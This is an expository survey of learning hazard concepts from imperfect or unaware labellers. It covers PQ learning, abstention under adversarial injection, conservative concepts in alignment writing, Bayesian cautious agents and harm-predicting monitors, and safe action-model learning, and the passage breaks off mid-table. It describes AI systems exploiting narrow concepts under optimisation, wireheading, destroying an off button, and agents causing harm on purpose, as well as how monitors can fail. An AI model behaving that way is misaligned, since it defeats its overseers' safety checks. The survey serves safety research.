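For example, suppose the class consists of *monotone DNF* rules, which join lists of required features with "or", as in (P and I) or (U and E). Under such a rule, adding a feature never makes a hazardous action safe, so a teacher who marks UE hazardous can't answer "?" for PUE.

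Now suppose the developers know that irreversible changes to production are hazardous and are unsure about unapproved transfers of data. They label UE, PUE and IUE "?", the four actions with both P and I "+", and the other nine "−". Frazier and colleagues proved that learning monotone DNF is still possible with such a teacher. The learner has to find two boundaries, one around the definite hazards and one around the possible hazards. A standard way to find a list of required features is to start with a flagged action and remove features while the answer stays the same:

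1. The learner asks about PIUE, and the answer is "+".
2. It removes P, then I, and both times the answer changes to "?", so it puts each feature back.
3. It removes U and then E, and the answer stays "+". The list {P, I} is therefore definitely hazardous.
4. It starts again from PIUE and this time treats "?" like "+". It can now remove P and I, but not U or E, so {U, E} is possibly hazardous.
5. It asks about PU, PE, IU and IE, the largest actions that contain neither list. All four are "−", so there are no other hazards, as far as the developers know.

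The learner can now block actions with P and I, allow the nine safe actions, and abstain on the other three. The two boundaries have the same role as S and G, but the gap between them comes from the teacher's uncertainty, so asking this teacher more questions won't close it.

Frazier and colleagues also showed that boxes can still be learned, where an instance is positive if each of several scores lies within a certain range. The gaps make learning much harder for some other classes, including conjunctions of Horn clauses. A *Horn clause* is a condition with at most one conclusion, such as "if a change is irreversible, somebody has approved it", and a conjunction requires several such conditions to hold at once. Frazier and colleagues proved that knowledge gaps make these conjunctions as hard to learn as general DNF, in which each list can require some features to be present and others to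 be absent. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning general DNF.

A single requirement, such as "irreversible" or "not approved", is a Horn clause, so each list of requirements in a general DNF is a conjunction of Horn clauses. Suppose the teacher knows only that one of ten such lists is the true concept. The teacher answers "−" when an action fits none of them, and "?" or "+" when it fits at least one. The learner has to learn the ten lists joined by "or" to tell which actions get "−".

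Missing answers are much harder to work around when they reflect what the teacher doesn't know than when they occur at random. *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, by Angluin and Slonim, studies a teacher who randomly fails to answer some questions. Even when half of the questions are expected to bring no information, their algorithm exactly identifies a monotone DNF with m lists over n features, using on the order of mn² questions. If the answer for one action is missing, the learner can get the same information by asking about similar actions. But when the developers don't know whether unapproved transfers are hazardous, the answers for all the similar actions are missing too.

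*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) lists another variant, in which the teacher chooses which questions to leave unanswered, up to a fixed number. Such a limit doesn't describe ignorance of a hazard well, because the number of actions affected by one unknown hazard can grow with the number of features. Not knowing about {U, E} affects three actions when there are four features, and about 197,000 when there are 20.

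Frazier's model handles gaps that the teacher is aware of. Developers who have never thought about data leaks will label UE "−" with full confidence, and the learner will reproduce that label. This meets the model's standard for success, because the learner has acquired everything the teacher knows. The consistency condition is also hard for people to meet, because they would have to notice every consequence of the labels they have already given.

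### Teachers who misjudge the learner or the boundary

A teacher can also know the hazards but be wrong about the learner. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, using a learner that keeps a score for every rule. Each time a rule contradicts a label, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's score. With η = 1, one contradiction eliminates a rule, as in a version space.

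Small mistakes in estimating the starting scores increase the learner's error only a little. If the teacher aims for an error rate of 5% and every estimated starting score is within 20% of the real one, the learner's error rate is at most 0.05 × 1.2/0.8, or 7.5%.

Devidze and colleagues proved that, for any given error in the estimated learning rate, there are problems in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. For example, if all 16 rules start with equal scores and η = 1, a learner shown the four examples for {P, I, U} picks the right rule every time. If η is really 0.5, the eight rules that require E lose only half of their score, as do {P, I}, {P, U} and {I, U}, so the learner picks the right rule only 14% of the time. Repeating the four examples ten times raises this to 99%.

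In their experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped too early, so they suggest checking the learner's real progress during teaching. A developer can do this by testing a hazard learner on new actions, but a developer who doesn't know about a hazard will grade those tests by the same incomplete standard.

Devidze and colleagues also considered a teacher who has correct labels for only some of the instances. Their guarantees for that case assume regularity conditions on the data. Some such condition is necessary, because a teacher can't teach a hazard if the labelled instances contain no trace of it.

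The learner can also make mistakes in applying a rule to an example. Suppose that, on each example, it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the true rule contradicts the label. If it eliminates rules after one contradiction, the true rule survives four examples with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) describes a "prudent" learner that instead counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks a rule with the highest count. If the learner's errors don't depend on the rule and have a probability below 50%, additional examples never reduce this learner's chance of success. This theorem assumes correctly labelled examples, so it doesn't show that more labels from people who overlook a hazard will help.

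Another approach combines many cheap labels with a few expert ones. *Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben David and Shamir, 2012) models "weak teachers" who are likely to label an instance correctly where similar instances all have the same true label, but may be less reliable near the boundary between labels. The learner gets weak labels on random instances and can also ask an expert to label instances it chooses. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the data, the weak labels reduce the number of expert labels the learner needs.

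This is a sensible model of tired or inexperienced reviewers, whose mistakes tend to fall on borderline cases. But reviewers who all overlook a hazard agree on the wrong label. If they don't know about data leaks, they all label UE, PUE and IUE safe, so a learner that sends the expert only actions with conflicting weak labels will never send these. To find this hazard, the developer must also send the expert some actions on which all the reviewers agree. If the overlooked hazard makes up 1% of those actions, a random sample of 299 contains at least one case with 95% probability, though the expert must still recognise it.

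### When deployment differs from the log

Sometimes the labellers would recognise a hazard, but the log contains no example of it. For example, the developer might collect the labels when the agent has no way to send data outside. If the agent later gets an email tool, statistical guarantees based on the log no longer cover what it does.

Without further help, no learner can guarantee a low error rate for arbitrary changes of this kind, because the new actions may have nothing in common with the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2020, called *PQ learning* after the letters P and Q for the two distributions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give the definition. The learner receives labelled actions from the log and unlabelled actions from deployment, and it may abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must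 meet two conditions:

- It misclassifies at most a share ε of deployment actions.
- It abstains on at most a share ε of actions like those in the log.

The second condition concerns the log because deployment could consist entirely of new kinds of actions, and a learner would then have to abstain on nearly all of them. The abstention rate in deployment is at most ε plus the *statistical distance* between the log and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions under the two distributions. If 10% of deployment actions use the new email tool and the rest resemble the log, the distance is 10%.

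The method of Goldwasser and colleagues first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for other rules that fit the log but differ from the classifier on the deployment actions. It abstains on the actions where they differ. Suppose the class allows lists joined by "or", and the log contains no transfers of data. Then {P, I} fits the log, and so does (P and I) or (U and E). These rules differ on the unapproved emails in deployment, so the learner abstains on those. It can ignore disagreements about actions that don't appear in deployment.

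This search requires an algorithm that finds the best rule for data with arbitrary label noise, which can take a very long time. Kalai and Kanade replaced it with a method called Slice-and-Dice:

1. The learner trains a classifier on the log.
2. It separates the actions that this classifier calls hazardous from those that it calls safe.
3. Within each group, it looks for rules that separate deployment actions from log actions.
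4. It abstains on the deployment actions that these rules single out.

For instance, it may find that, among the actions judged safe, "unapproved and sends data outside" describes many deployment actions but none from the log.

The second step is necessary for some classes. Suppose each rule is a line through the origin that separates hazardous points from safe ones. The log contains two points opposite each other across the origin, and deployment adds another such pair. The old labels don't determine the new ones, so the learner should abstain on the new pair. But every line through the origin puts opposite points on different sides, so no rule in the class can separate the new pair from the old pair. Once the learner splits the points by verdict, each group has one old point and one new point, and a line through the origin can separate the old point from the new one.

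The rules in the third step must not single out actions that resemble the log. This is a one-sided requirement like those in reliable agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade proved that an efficient algorithm for PQ learning gives one for reliable learning, and vice versa. They also gave evidence that both are harder than ordinary PAC learning and easier than learning with arbitrary noise. The obstacle is computing time, since the number of examples needed in all these models grows at most polynomially with the VC dimension. An efficient PQ learner for lists of features would solve the long-open problem of PAC learning general DNF, so even the simple class in the main example may be infeasible to learn when there are many features.

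PQ learning can detect that the agent has begun to do new things. It assumes the true concept is in the class, so a learner limited to the 16 lists could label UE safe even though the log contains nothing like it. It also can't help if unaware labellers marked unapproved transfers already in the log as safe. Those actions are then familiar and every surviving rule fits their labels, so nothing prompts the learner to abstain.

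### Unusual actions mixed into the stream

PQ learning needs a batch of deployment actions before it can judge any of them, but an agent's monitor usually has to judge each action as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* studies this second case. In its model, an attacker may insert any number of unusual actions, and the learner may abstain on those without penalty. Heinzler later extended the model to noisy labels.

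The unanimous learner already copes well with such attacks if the class is simple. The inserted actions have correct labels, so they can't make a unanimous judgement wrong, and they can't cause extra abstentions on ordinary actions because each correct label can only shrink the disagreement region. For a single threshold on a risk score, the learner is expected to abstain on at most about 28 of a million ordinary actions, however many actions the attacker inserts.

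When a class has a large star number, the unanimous learner would abstain on too many ordinary actions. The learner in the 2023 paper risks some mistakes on these classes. It judges an action when an error would reveal a lot about the concept, and otherwise abstains. If it knows the distribution of ordinary actions, its expected number of errors over T rounds is at most a constant times d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. For lists of 20 features and a million rounds, d² ln T is about 5,500, while the star number of the class is at least 184,756.

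Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Without it, the 2023 paper had error bounds of roughly √T, and only for boxes and classes of VC dimension one. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some classes of VC dimension one, every learner that doesn't know the distribution must make on the order of √T errors.

Their proof uses a tree, which can be pictured as folders within folders. The hazardous folders form one chain from the top folder downwards. For a million rounds, the construction works as follows:

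1. The attacker divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000.
2. In each block, every action touches a random subfolder of a folder on the chain. There are 1,000 such subfolders, and only one of them is hazardous.
3. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary actions. The attacker inserts all the others, and they look exactly the same.

If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the action was ordinary and the abstention counts as an error. If it judges the action safe, its chance of missing the hazard is, on average, at least about 1 in 2,700. Either way, the expected number of errors over a million rounds is at least about 370.

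Edelman and Goel also found a method for halfspaces with two scores. Its number of errors over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring other factors. Earlier work had shown that, for this class, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can defeat any learner that isn't allowed to abstain.

Both papers assume that the learner sees the correct label after every round and that the labels always fit some rule in the class. When the labellers are unaware of a hazard, the first assumption fails on the actions that involve it. Suppose a learner with a class that allows "or" abstains on UE and asks the developers, who answer "safe". The learner then eliminates the true concept and allows every later UE. If the agent had refused the action without asking, no wrong label would have entered the data, and the agent would keep refusing. The 2023 paper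 mentions a variant in which the learner gets no label when it abstains, and the paper's method for a known distribution still works there. However, an agent that refuses without asking also keeps refusing safe actions it has wrongly flagged until somebody reviews them.

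## Arguments in AI alignment for cautious concepts and for asking

An agent that refuses without asking can avoid a hazard that its labellers have never thought of. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for building this caution into the concepts a system learns. Most of them make "acceptable" the positive label, so the narrow concept of "acceptable" they recommend corresponds to the broad hazard rules in G.

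### Why a list of poisons is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for cautious concepts in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. He starts with a person who answers "yes" to the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. The simple rule "all odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also accepts −1. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts only nine numbers, "primes from 3 to 19" accepts seven, and a bare list of the examples accepts four. A *conservative concept* accepts as few instances as possible while staying simple, so the bare list doesn't qualify.

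In the main example, a developer shows a powerful AI system five burritos and five other objects, and asks for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. A learner that picks the simplest rule separating the two groups does not need to add "not poisonous". The developer could include a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it "no", but the learner might still accept one containing ricin. If the developer adds a ricin example too, the learner might still accept a burrito containing radioactive iodine. Conservatism favours a narrow rule, and is meant to remove the need to think of every poison. All five good burritos lack ricin, so a narrow rule can exclude ricin even without an example that contains it.

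With only a few examples, a rule that required everything they share would be far too narrow. Suppose the learner also records 1,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with safety, and each is present in half of all good burritos, independently of the others. Five examples all agree on a given feature with probability 1/16, so the rule would contain about 62 irrelevant requirements. A random good burrito would meet all of them with probability 2⁻⁶². With 20 examples, the expected number of irrelevant requirements falls to 0.002.

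Yudkowsky relies on simplicity to remove such requirements when examples are few. However, "contains no ricin" is no more complicated than "contains no coriander", so the learner cannot use a preference for short rules to decide which one matters. It needs background knowledge about food, just as it needed background knowledge to prefer the feature P to the contrived P*.

Yudkowsky also wants the concept drawn around the causes of the images rather than the images themselves, because two burritos can look identical on camera when only one is poisonous. An early alignment proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. With a simple concept of a smile, the AI might turn all available matter into microscopic smiley faces. A conservative concept might accept only smiles on the heads of humans who are experiencing pleasure. That is closer to the intention but still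 not safe, since the AI might produce the smiles with heroin. A coding agent would make the equivalent mistake if it learned to recognize approval by how it looks in a log instead of by whether anybody gave it.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to methods. A system following a *conservative plan* makes the burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than by building nanomachines. If an unusual step has other advantages, the system can flag it and ask the user.

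### Searching for the worst acceptable burrito

Yudkowsky also identifies the proposal's main weakness, which is that strong optimisation may find dangerous instances that a narrow concept still accepts. Suppose the concept accepts a million burritos, one of which contains a lethal poison. A system that picks at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the poisoned burrito, but one that picks the burrito with the longest shelf life will choose it every time if the poison is also the best preservative. Making the concept ten times narrower helps only if it excludes that burrito.

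A low average error rate does not protect against such a search. Acting on G protects against it in the realisable case, but an optimiser can still benefit from any hazard that the class cannot express. For example, the four features cannot distinguish a colleague's branches from an agent's own temporary files, so an agent whose goal is to free disk space would have a reason to delete both.

Yudkowsky suggests two remedies. The system could refer unusual steps to a person, which has the usual problems of human review. Or it could treat an instance as unusual if it is the only one in the concept with the property the optimiser selects for, like the lethal burrito with its record shelf life. He notes a difficulty with the second remedy: every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

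### Is it just a penalty on false positives?

Commenters on the Arbital article suggested that a conservative concept is simply what a classifier learns if it is trained very strongly to avoid false positives. One wrote a training objective that weights false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives and adds a penalty for complexity. The reply to the first suggestion was that every classifier is trained to avoid false positives, and that the real difficulty is training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

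The number example supports the reply. "All odd numbers" and "primes from 3 to 19" both make no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes neither rule's score, so the complexity penalty selects "all odd numbers". A penalty on false positives matters when no rule fits all the labels, but here several rules do. To favour the narrower rule, the objective would also have to penalise rules for accepting *unlabelled* numbers. The commenter who proposed the formula thought that any remaining difference would be a matter of detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning.

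### Which generalisation does the proposal rely on?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that conservative concepts need much separate work. In a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) proposed keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and making the object most likely to be a burrito instead of the most burrito-like one. Suppose three rules are equally likely: a good burrito is less than one hour old, less than four hours old, or between ten minutes and two hours old. A system that learned "fresher is better" would make the burrito as fresh as physically possible. Christiano's system could choose one 30 minutes old, which satisfies all three rules.

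Yudkowsky replied that this works only if one of the hypotheses is that a burrito can be too fresh. He also worried that the system might model the people who judge burritos and build a strange object whose appearance makes them certain that it is a burrito. The unanimous learner also chooses an object that every plausible rule accepts, and it too requires the true rule to be among those rules.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two things that the proposal might rely on:

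- The system learns from examples, and people hope that it extends "burrito" to new objects in the way they intended.
- A judging process that people can actually run defines what counts as a burrito, and the system only has to avoid mistakes about its verdicts.

Christiano felt hopeless about the first case but argued that ordinary training is enough in the second. If a learner can easily acquire the concept "definitely a burrito", it can earn a high reward by making definite burritos, so developers don't need to make it conservative by hand. Yudkowsky asked whether this argument assumed a judge that the system could not take over or fool with poisons unknown to the judge's makers.

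Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more capable than the system that makes the burritos. If the judge evaluates 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the producer did and still use half as many in total. He thought this was probably right but was not certain, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a way for the judge to succeed.

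Occasionally evaluating a producer's output can train it to stop making frequent mistakes, but this protects much less against a single disaster. If 1% of burritos are inspected, a lethal one has a 99% chance of escaping inspection. Giving the judge more resources also doesn't help if the judge still fails to recognise the poison.

### Asking which concept was meant

A person can resolve an ambiguity only if the learner notices it. The usual illustration is a fable about a neural network trained to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) adds a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. In his laboratory, a classifier told kinds of bugs apart by the size of the bubbles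 in the microscope slides, because the laboratory had made the slides for each kind on a different day.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* contrasts this problem with ordinary label queries. Suppose the learner considers only brightness, with 1,000 possible thresholds, and asks about blank images of intermediate brightness. The user doesn't know why it is asking and truthfully labels each one "no tank". After about ten answers, the learner concludes that only very bright images contain tanks. Its questions were efficient and the answers were correct, but none of the questions tested whether brightness was the right feature. A person who looked at the original photographs might ask "Do you mean tanks or sunshine?"

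Label queries can also settle whether the concept is "tank" or "sunshine" if the hypothesis class contains both. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner that finds a picture to which the two rules give different labels and asks for the correct one. If we add one tank rule to the 1,000 brightness thresholds, a learner that always tries to halve the remaining rules still asks roughly ten questions about brightness before it asks about a very sunny forest with no tank. A question about the concept would rule out all 1,000 thresholds at once.

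Asking about the concept can also help reveal hazards that it misses. A reviewer who judges hundreds of actions one by one may never think about data leaks. If the learner instead shows its rule, "hazardous if irreversible and on a production system", a reviewer who knows that leaks are dangerous is more likely to notice that the rule doesn't cover them.

The Arbital article suggests three ways a learner might find a second idea:

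1. It can look for a much narrower, slightly more complicated rule that also fits.
2. It can generate random instances of the concept it has learned and test whether a second program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. Random sunny scenes would mostly lack tanks, so this would be easy in the fable.
3. It can block the concept it has learned and train again to see whether a different concept fits.

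These proposals come without guarantees. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules. Bayesian classifiers can become uncertain in the right places only if they have the right variables, such as one for whether light levels matter. *Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time, which is not good enough when a single error could be disastrous.

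A commenter on the Arbital article thought that a fairly capable reasoner could already work out how a person would classify the new images, so it would lack only the motivation to ask. The reply was that we can't assume this ability in a system that has to learn by induction what a "user" is, or what a user wants.

### Staying close to natural examples

Another way to handle strong optimisation is to limit the search itself. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor proposes a system that learns a probability distribution b over natural burritos, using an idealised form of induction that would need unlimited computing power. A burrito drawn from b should be about as safe as one made in the usual way. However, the system makes its burritos in a nanofactory, which may be unable to produce most natural ones. If the only burritos it can make contain dangerous nanomachines,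 then drawing from b and keeping only feasible burritos will always produce a dangerous one.

Taylor therefore measures how far the distribution f that the system actually uses departs from b. Its *bits of unnaturalness* are

k = log₂ (max f(x)/b(x)),

where the maximum is over all burritos x. If f is b restricted to feasible burritos, and one natural burrito in eight is feasible, then k = 3.

A low k limits the expected harm. By definition, f(x) is at most 2ᵏ b(x) for every burrito. Multiplying both sides by the harm each burrito does, which can't be negative, and summing over all burritos shows that the expected harm under f is at most 2ᵏ times the expected harm under b. If one natural burrito in a billion is lethal, then 3 bits allow at most eight in a billion, and 20 bits allow about one in a thousand. Always choosing one particular burrito out of a million equally likely ones takes about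 20 bits, so a limit of 3 bits would prevent the shelf-life optimiser from doing so.

Taylor points out that every new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old ways were unlikely to produce, so the limit could paralyse the system even when the new method is harmless. Taylor also notes that unnaturalness accumulates, so 20 independently drawn burritos with 1 bit each have 20 bits in total. A long sequence could reveal most of f, which might contain a dangerous message.

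Stuart Armstrong raised another objection in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst makes all food slightly radioactive while the system is learning. The radiation then fades, so every normal burrito the system can make looks unnatural. Some training burritos contained bits of tin foil, so b allows a little metal. A burrito full of nanomachines that restore the old level of radioactivity would count as more natural than a normal one.

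Armstrong's example doesn't violate the bound, because a strict limit could rule out both kinds of burrito. The danger is that a developer who sees the system refuse to make any normal burrito may relax the limit or give the system more options, and the measure would then favour the nanomachines.

### Could a cautious labeller extend itself?

A natural way to reduce the number of undecided cases is to add the cases the learner has judged safe to its examples and train it again. Suppose a cautious labeller never calls a hazardous case safe and can always settle at least one of the remaining cases, whichever ones it has already settled. Then no error enters the data, and the process can stop only when every case is settled, at which point the labeller would be perfect.

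That conclusion is hard to believe if the original examples were all easy questions of fact. An operation that turned a pet dog into its own mirror image would leave every organ healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. The same operation on a diamond would do no harm that its owner cares about. A labeller that extends "unharmed" correctly to both cases must know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, which it did not learn from the easy examples. This suggests that no such labeller can exist, although nobody has turned the argument into a proof.

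One reply is that the true concept may leave some cases undefined. If somebody takes a diamond apart atom by atom and rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. The labeller could mark such cases as ambiguous and stop extending itself there, while a planner could still choose plans whose outcomes are clear. The mirrored dog example weakens this reply, because the labeller also needs to know what people value to recognise where to stop.

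The version-space results suggest that the premise is wrong. When the unanimous learner adds one of its own judgements as a label, every surviving rule already agrees with it, so the label eliminates no rules and the learner can judge no new cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no zero-risk learner can judge more cases than this one from the same labels and hypothesis class. A labeller that keeps making progress must therefore risk mistakes or get information from elsewhere, such as new observations or a better hypothesis class. Any knowledge of people's values would also have to come from such outside sources.

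### Extending a concept when the world changes

Armstrong argues that AI systems will eventually have to extend human concepts, because training data never cover every situation. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts, defines concept extrapolation as the skill of safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one. Armstrong says this skill is necessary because of *model splintering*, in which the features a goal depends on break down in new situations.

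In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI rewarded for images of smiling people. Those images all have the word "happy" written on them, while images of other people have the word "sad". The AI then learns to change the text. Its reward could now depend on the face or on the word, and Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two can differ and generate both candidate rewards.

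Unlabelled data can show which candidate features matter. Suppose every training image shows either two zeros, stacked vertically and labelled "zero", or two ones, stacked the same way and labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also work as a feature. If the AI later sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. PQ learning uses unlabelled actions in a similar way, to find where rules that fit the training data disagree in deployment.

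Armstrong's most optimistic claim is about an AI trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits the data is that the videos themselves are the goal. Once developers rule this out, he expects one of the next-best hypotheses to be that the goal is for real people to be happy, because that fits the data far better than, say, a goal about stock prices. He says in the interview that he strongly believes this but has not proved it.

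Armstrong restated his case in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), arguing that most standard failures of alignment are failures to generalise values. For example, a system *wireheads* when it gains control of its reward signal and treats the signal as the goal, instead of as information about the goal. Optimisation makes these failures worse, because it pushes a system towards unusual cases in which the stated goal and the intended one differ. Armstrong concludes that developers can't divide alignment into simpler problems to solve separately. His example is an AI that is indifferent to being switched off, which won't try to stop anyone from pressing the off button but might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin.

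The same difficulty affects proposals to ask for human feedback. An AI that asks an "informed" and "uncoerced" person has to decide which facts to mention and what counts as pressure. Armstrong argues that nobody can define these terms for every possible future. An AI that asks about a disputed action therefore still needs some ability to extend concepts to new cases.

One objection is that language models already have this ability to some extent, because they learn from so much human writing about values. Armstrong answers that a system can know what people would want without making it its goal. Another objection is that the theory is very broad. If every failure counts as a failure to generalise, the theory doesn't help developers choose a method, and Armstrong accepts that grouping these problems together is a judgement call. Success would also carry a risk, because Armstrong expects research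 on generalising values to make AI systems more capable as well. The second part of the work covers the practice and dangers of the approach (Armstrong, 2026).

### Cautious Bayesian agents

There are theorems about Bayesian versions of these ideas. A Bayesian learner gives each theory about the world a starting probability, the *prior*, and updates it after each observation to get the *posterior*. An observation that contradicts a theory lowers the theory's probability but does not always eliminate it.

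If the observations follow one of the theories, and that theory has prior w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δw. The proof uses the reciprocal of this posterior, which on average never rises from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent's own actions can influence them.

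With 16 equally likely rules and δ = 1%, the true rule's posterior stays above 1/1,600 with 99% probability. In the earlier example, the true rule is {P, I} and a reviewer wrongly marks PI safe. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the four labels give {P, I} a posterior of about 5% and {P, I, U} a posterior of 44%. The average over all the rules, weighted by posterior, gives PI only a 6% chance of being hazardous. A learner that blocks every action flagged by any rule with a posterior above 1/1,600 will still block PI, but it will also block every other action except the one with no features.

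Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent with this kind of caution in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It keeps the theories with the highest posterior probability, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case reward under those theories, and it can defer to a mentor instead of acting. In the example with 16 rules, β has to be about 99.94% to ensure that the true rule is kept with 99% probability.

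Their agent can avoid hazards that nobody has described. Suppose no one has ever sent data outside the organisation. One theory predicts that doing so is harmless, and another is identical except that it predicts no reward ever again once data is sent. Both fit the past equally well, so observation can't change their relative probabilities. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second theory and avoids being the first to send data outside. Cohen and Hutter proved, under an assumption about the class of theories, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing such unprecedented events with probability at least 1 − δ. They also proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero.

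This protection depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor doesn't know about data leaks and sends a customer list to a stranger, this sets a precedent, and the agent can conclude that such transfers are acceptable unless it observes the harm. The agent also avoids harmless actions that nobody has tried. It is an idealised design, not an efficient algorithm.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This is demanding, since a 99.9% chance of safety per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent may ask a mentor, and it can apply an answer to similar situations.

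They proved that in general an agent must keep asking in a constant share of rounds or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, because the mentor's policy may be so irregular that an answer about one situation reveals little about others. However, if the class of possible mentor policies is learnable in the standard online setting, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and the gap between its chance of staying safe and the mentor's can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to environments in which actions have lasting effects.

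*Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of an alignment newsletter, questions whether research of this kind addresses the main danger. Its author thinks an AI system is extremely unlikely to take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and worries much more about one that does so on purpose. Accidents are a concern for smaller disasters, as Anthropic's examples of over-eager agents show. The objection is stronger for catastrophes, because an agent that wants to cause harm has no reason to ask.

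A separate monitor can block an action whatever the agent's motive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed one that looks for cautious but plausible theories. For each proposed action, it finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. If the true theory has the highest posterior of all, then the theory that the monitor finds predicts at least as much harm as the true one:

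1. The monitor's theory has the highest product, so its product is at least that of the true theory.
2. Its posterior is no higher than that of the true theory.
3. Its predicted harm must therefore be at least as high.

When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior under mild conditions, but the monitor has no way to detect when that has happened. For other data, the monitor takes the highest risk predicted by any theory in a set of plausible theories that contains the true one with high probability. The cut-off for including theories in this set must be low enough for the true theory's prior, which nobody knows in practice, and searching a realistic set of theories is an open problem.

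The monitor could also have goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train one that is unlikely to develop any. They rewrite its training data to separate claims from facts, so a reviewer's statement that an action is safe counts as evidence about the action, not as established truth. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, and training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions in the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α, compared with abstaining. With natural logarithms and α = ln 2, for example, the guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would more than double the odds of harm.

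Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They assume that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that such predictors are rare at the start of training and that training does not favour them. If a disaster required 50 underestimates, each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of all 50 would be 10⁻⁵⁰.

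Such errors can occur together through ignorance, without any goal. If a predictor's data contain no sign that leaks are harmful, it may underestimate the danger of every unapproved transfer. The paper does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, and its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the truth.

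## Experiments in planning and robotics

In planning and robotics, researchers can check a learner against the true rule because they wrote the simulator or placed the obstacle. Several of their learners also keep every rule that fits the labelled examples and report which judgements those examples settle. "Hazard" has a narrow meaning in this work. In planning it is an action that would fail, and in robotics it is usually a position the robot must not enter.

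### Learning which actions will work

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. It needs an *action model*, which gives each action's *preconditions* (the facts that must hold beforehand) and *effects* (the facts the action makes true). Writing these models by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers try to learn them from demonstrations. A demonstration records the state before an action and either the resulting state or the action's failure.

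In 2017, Stern and Juba began research on *safe action model learning*. They aimed to learn a model whose plans an agent can carry out to the goal without any step failing. Later papers by Juba, Stern and others extended the approach to action templates such as "pick up block x", to worlds where outcomes depend on chance, and to numerical quantities. Aineto and Scala's *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) connected this work to version spaces. A safe model corresponds to one boundary of the version space, and their algorithm, VSLAM, keeps track of both boundaries.

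The positive label in their paper means "executable", so their most specific rule permits the fewest actions. It corresponds to G when "hazardous" is the positive label. An action is executable if *all* its preconditions hold, so it fails if *any* of them is missing. This is the "any of" form of hazard, for which a learner needs only safe examples to avoid missing hazards.

Suppose a robot is learning when it can pick up a block. The state consists of four facts: whether the robot's hand is empty, whether the block is clear (has nothing on top), whether the block is on the table, and whether a lamp is on. VSLAM updates the two boundaries as follows.

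| Demonstration | Most cautious rule requires | Most permissive rule requires |
|---|---|---|
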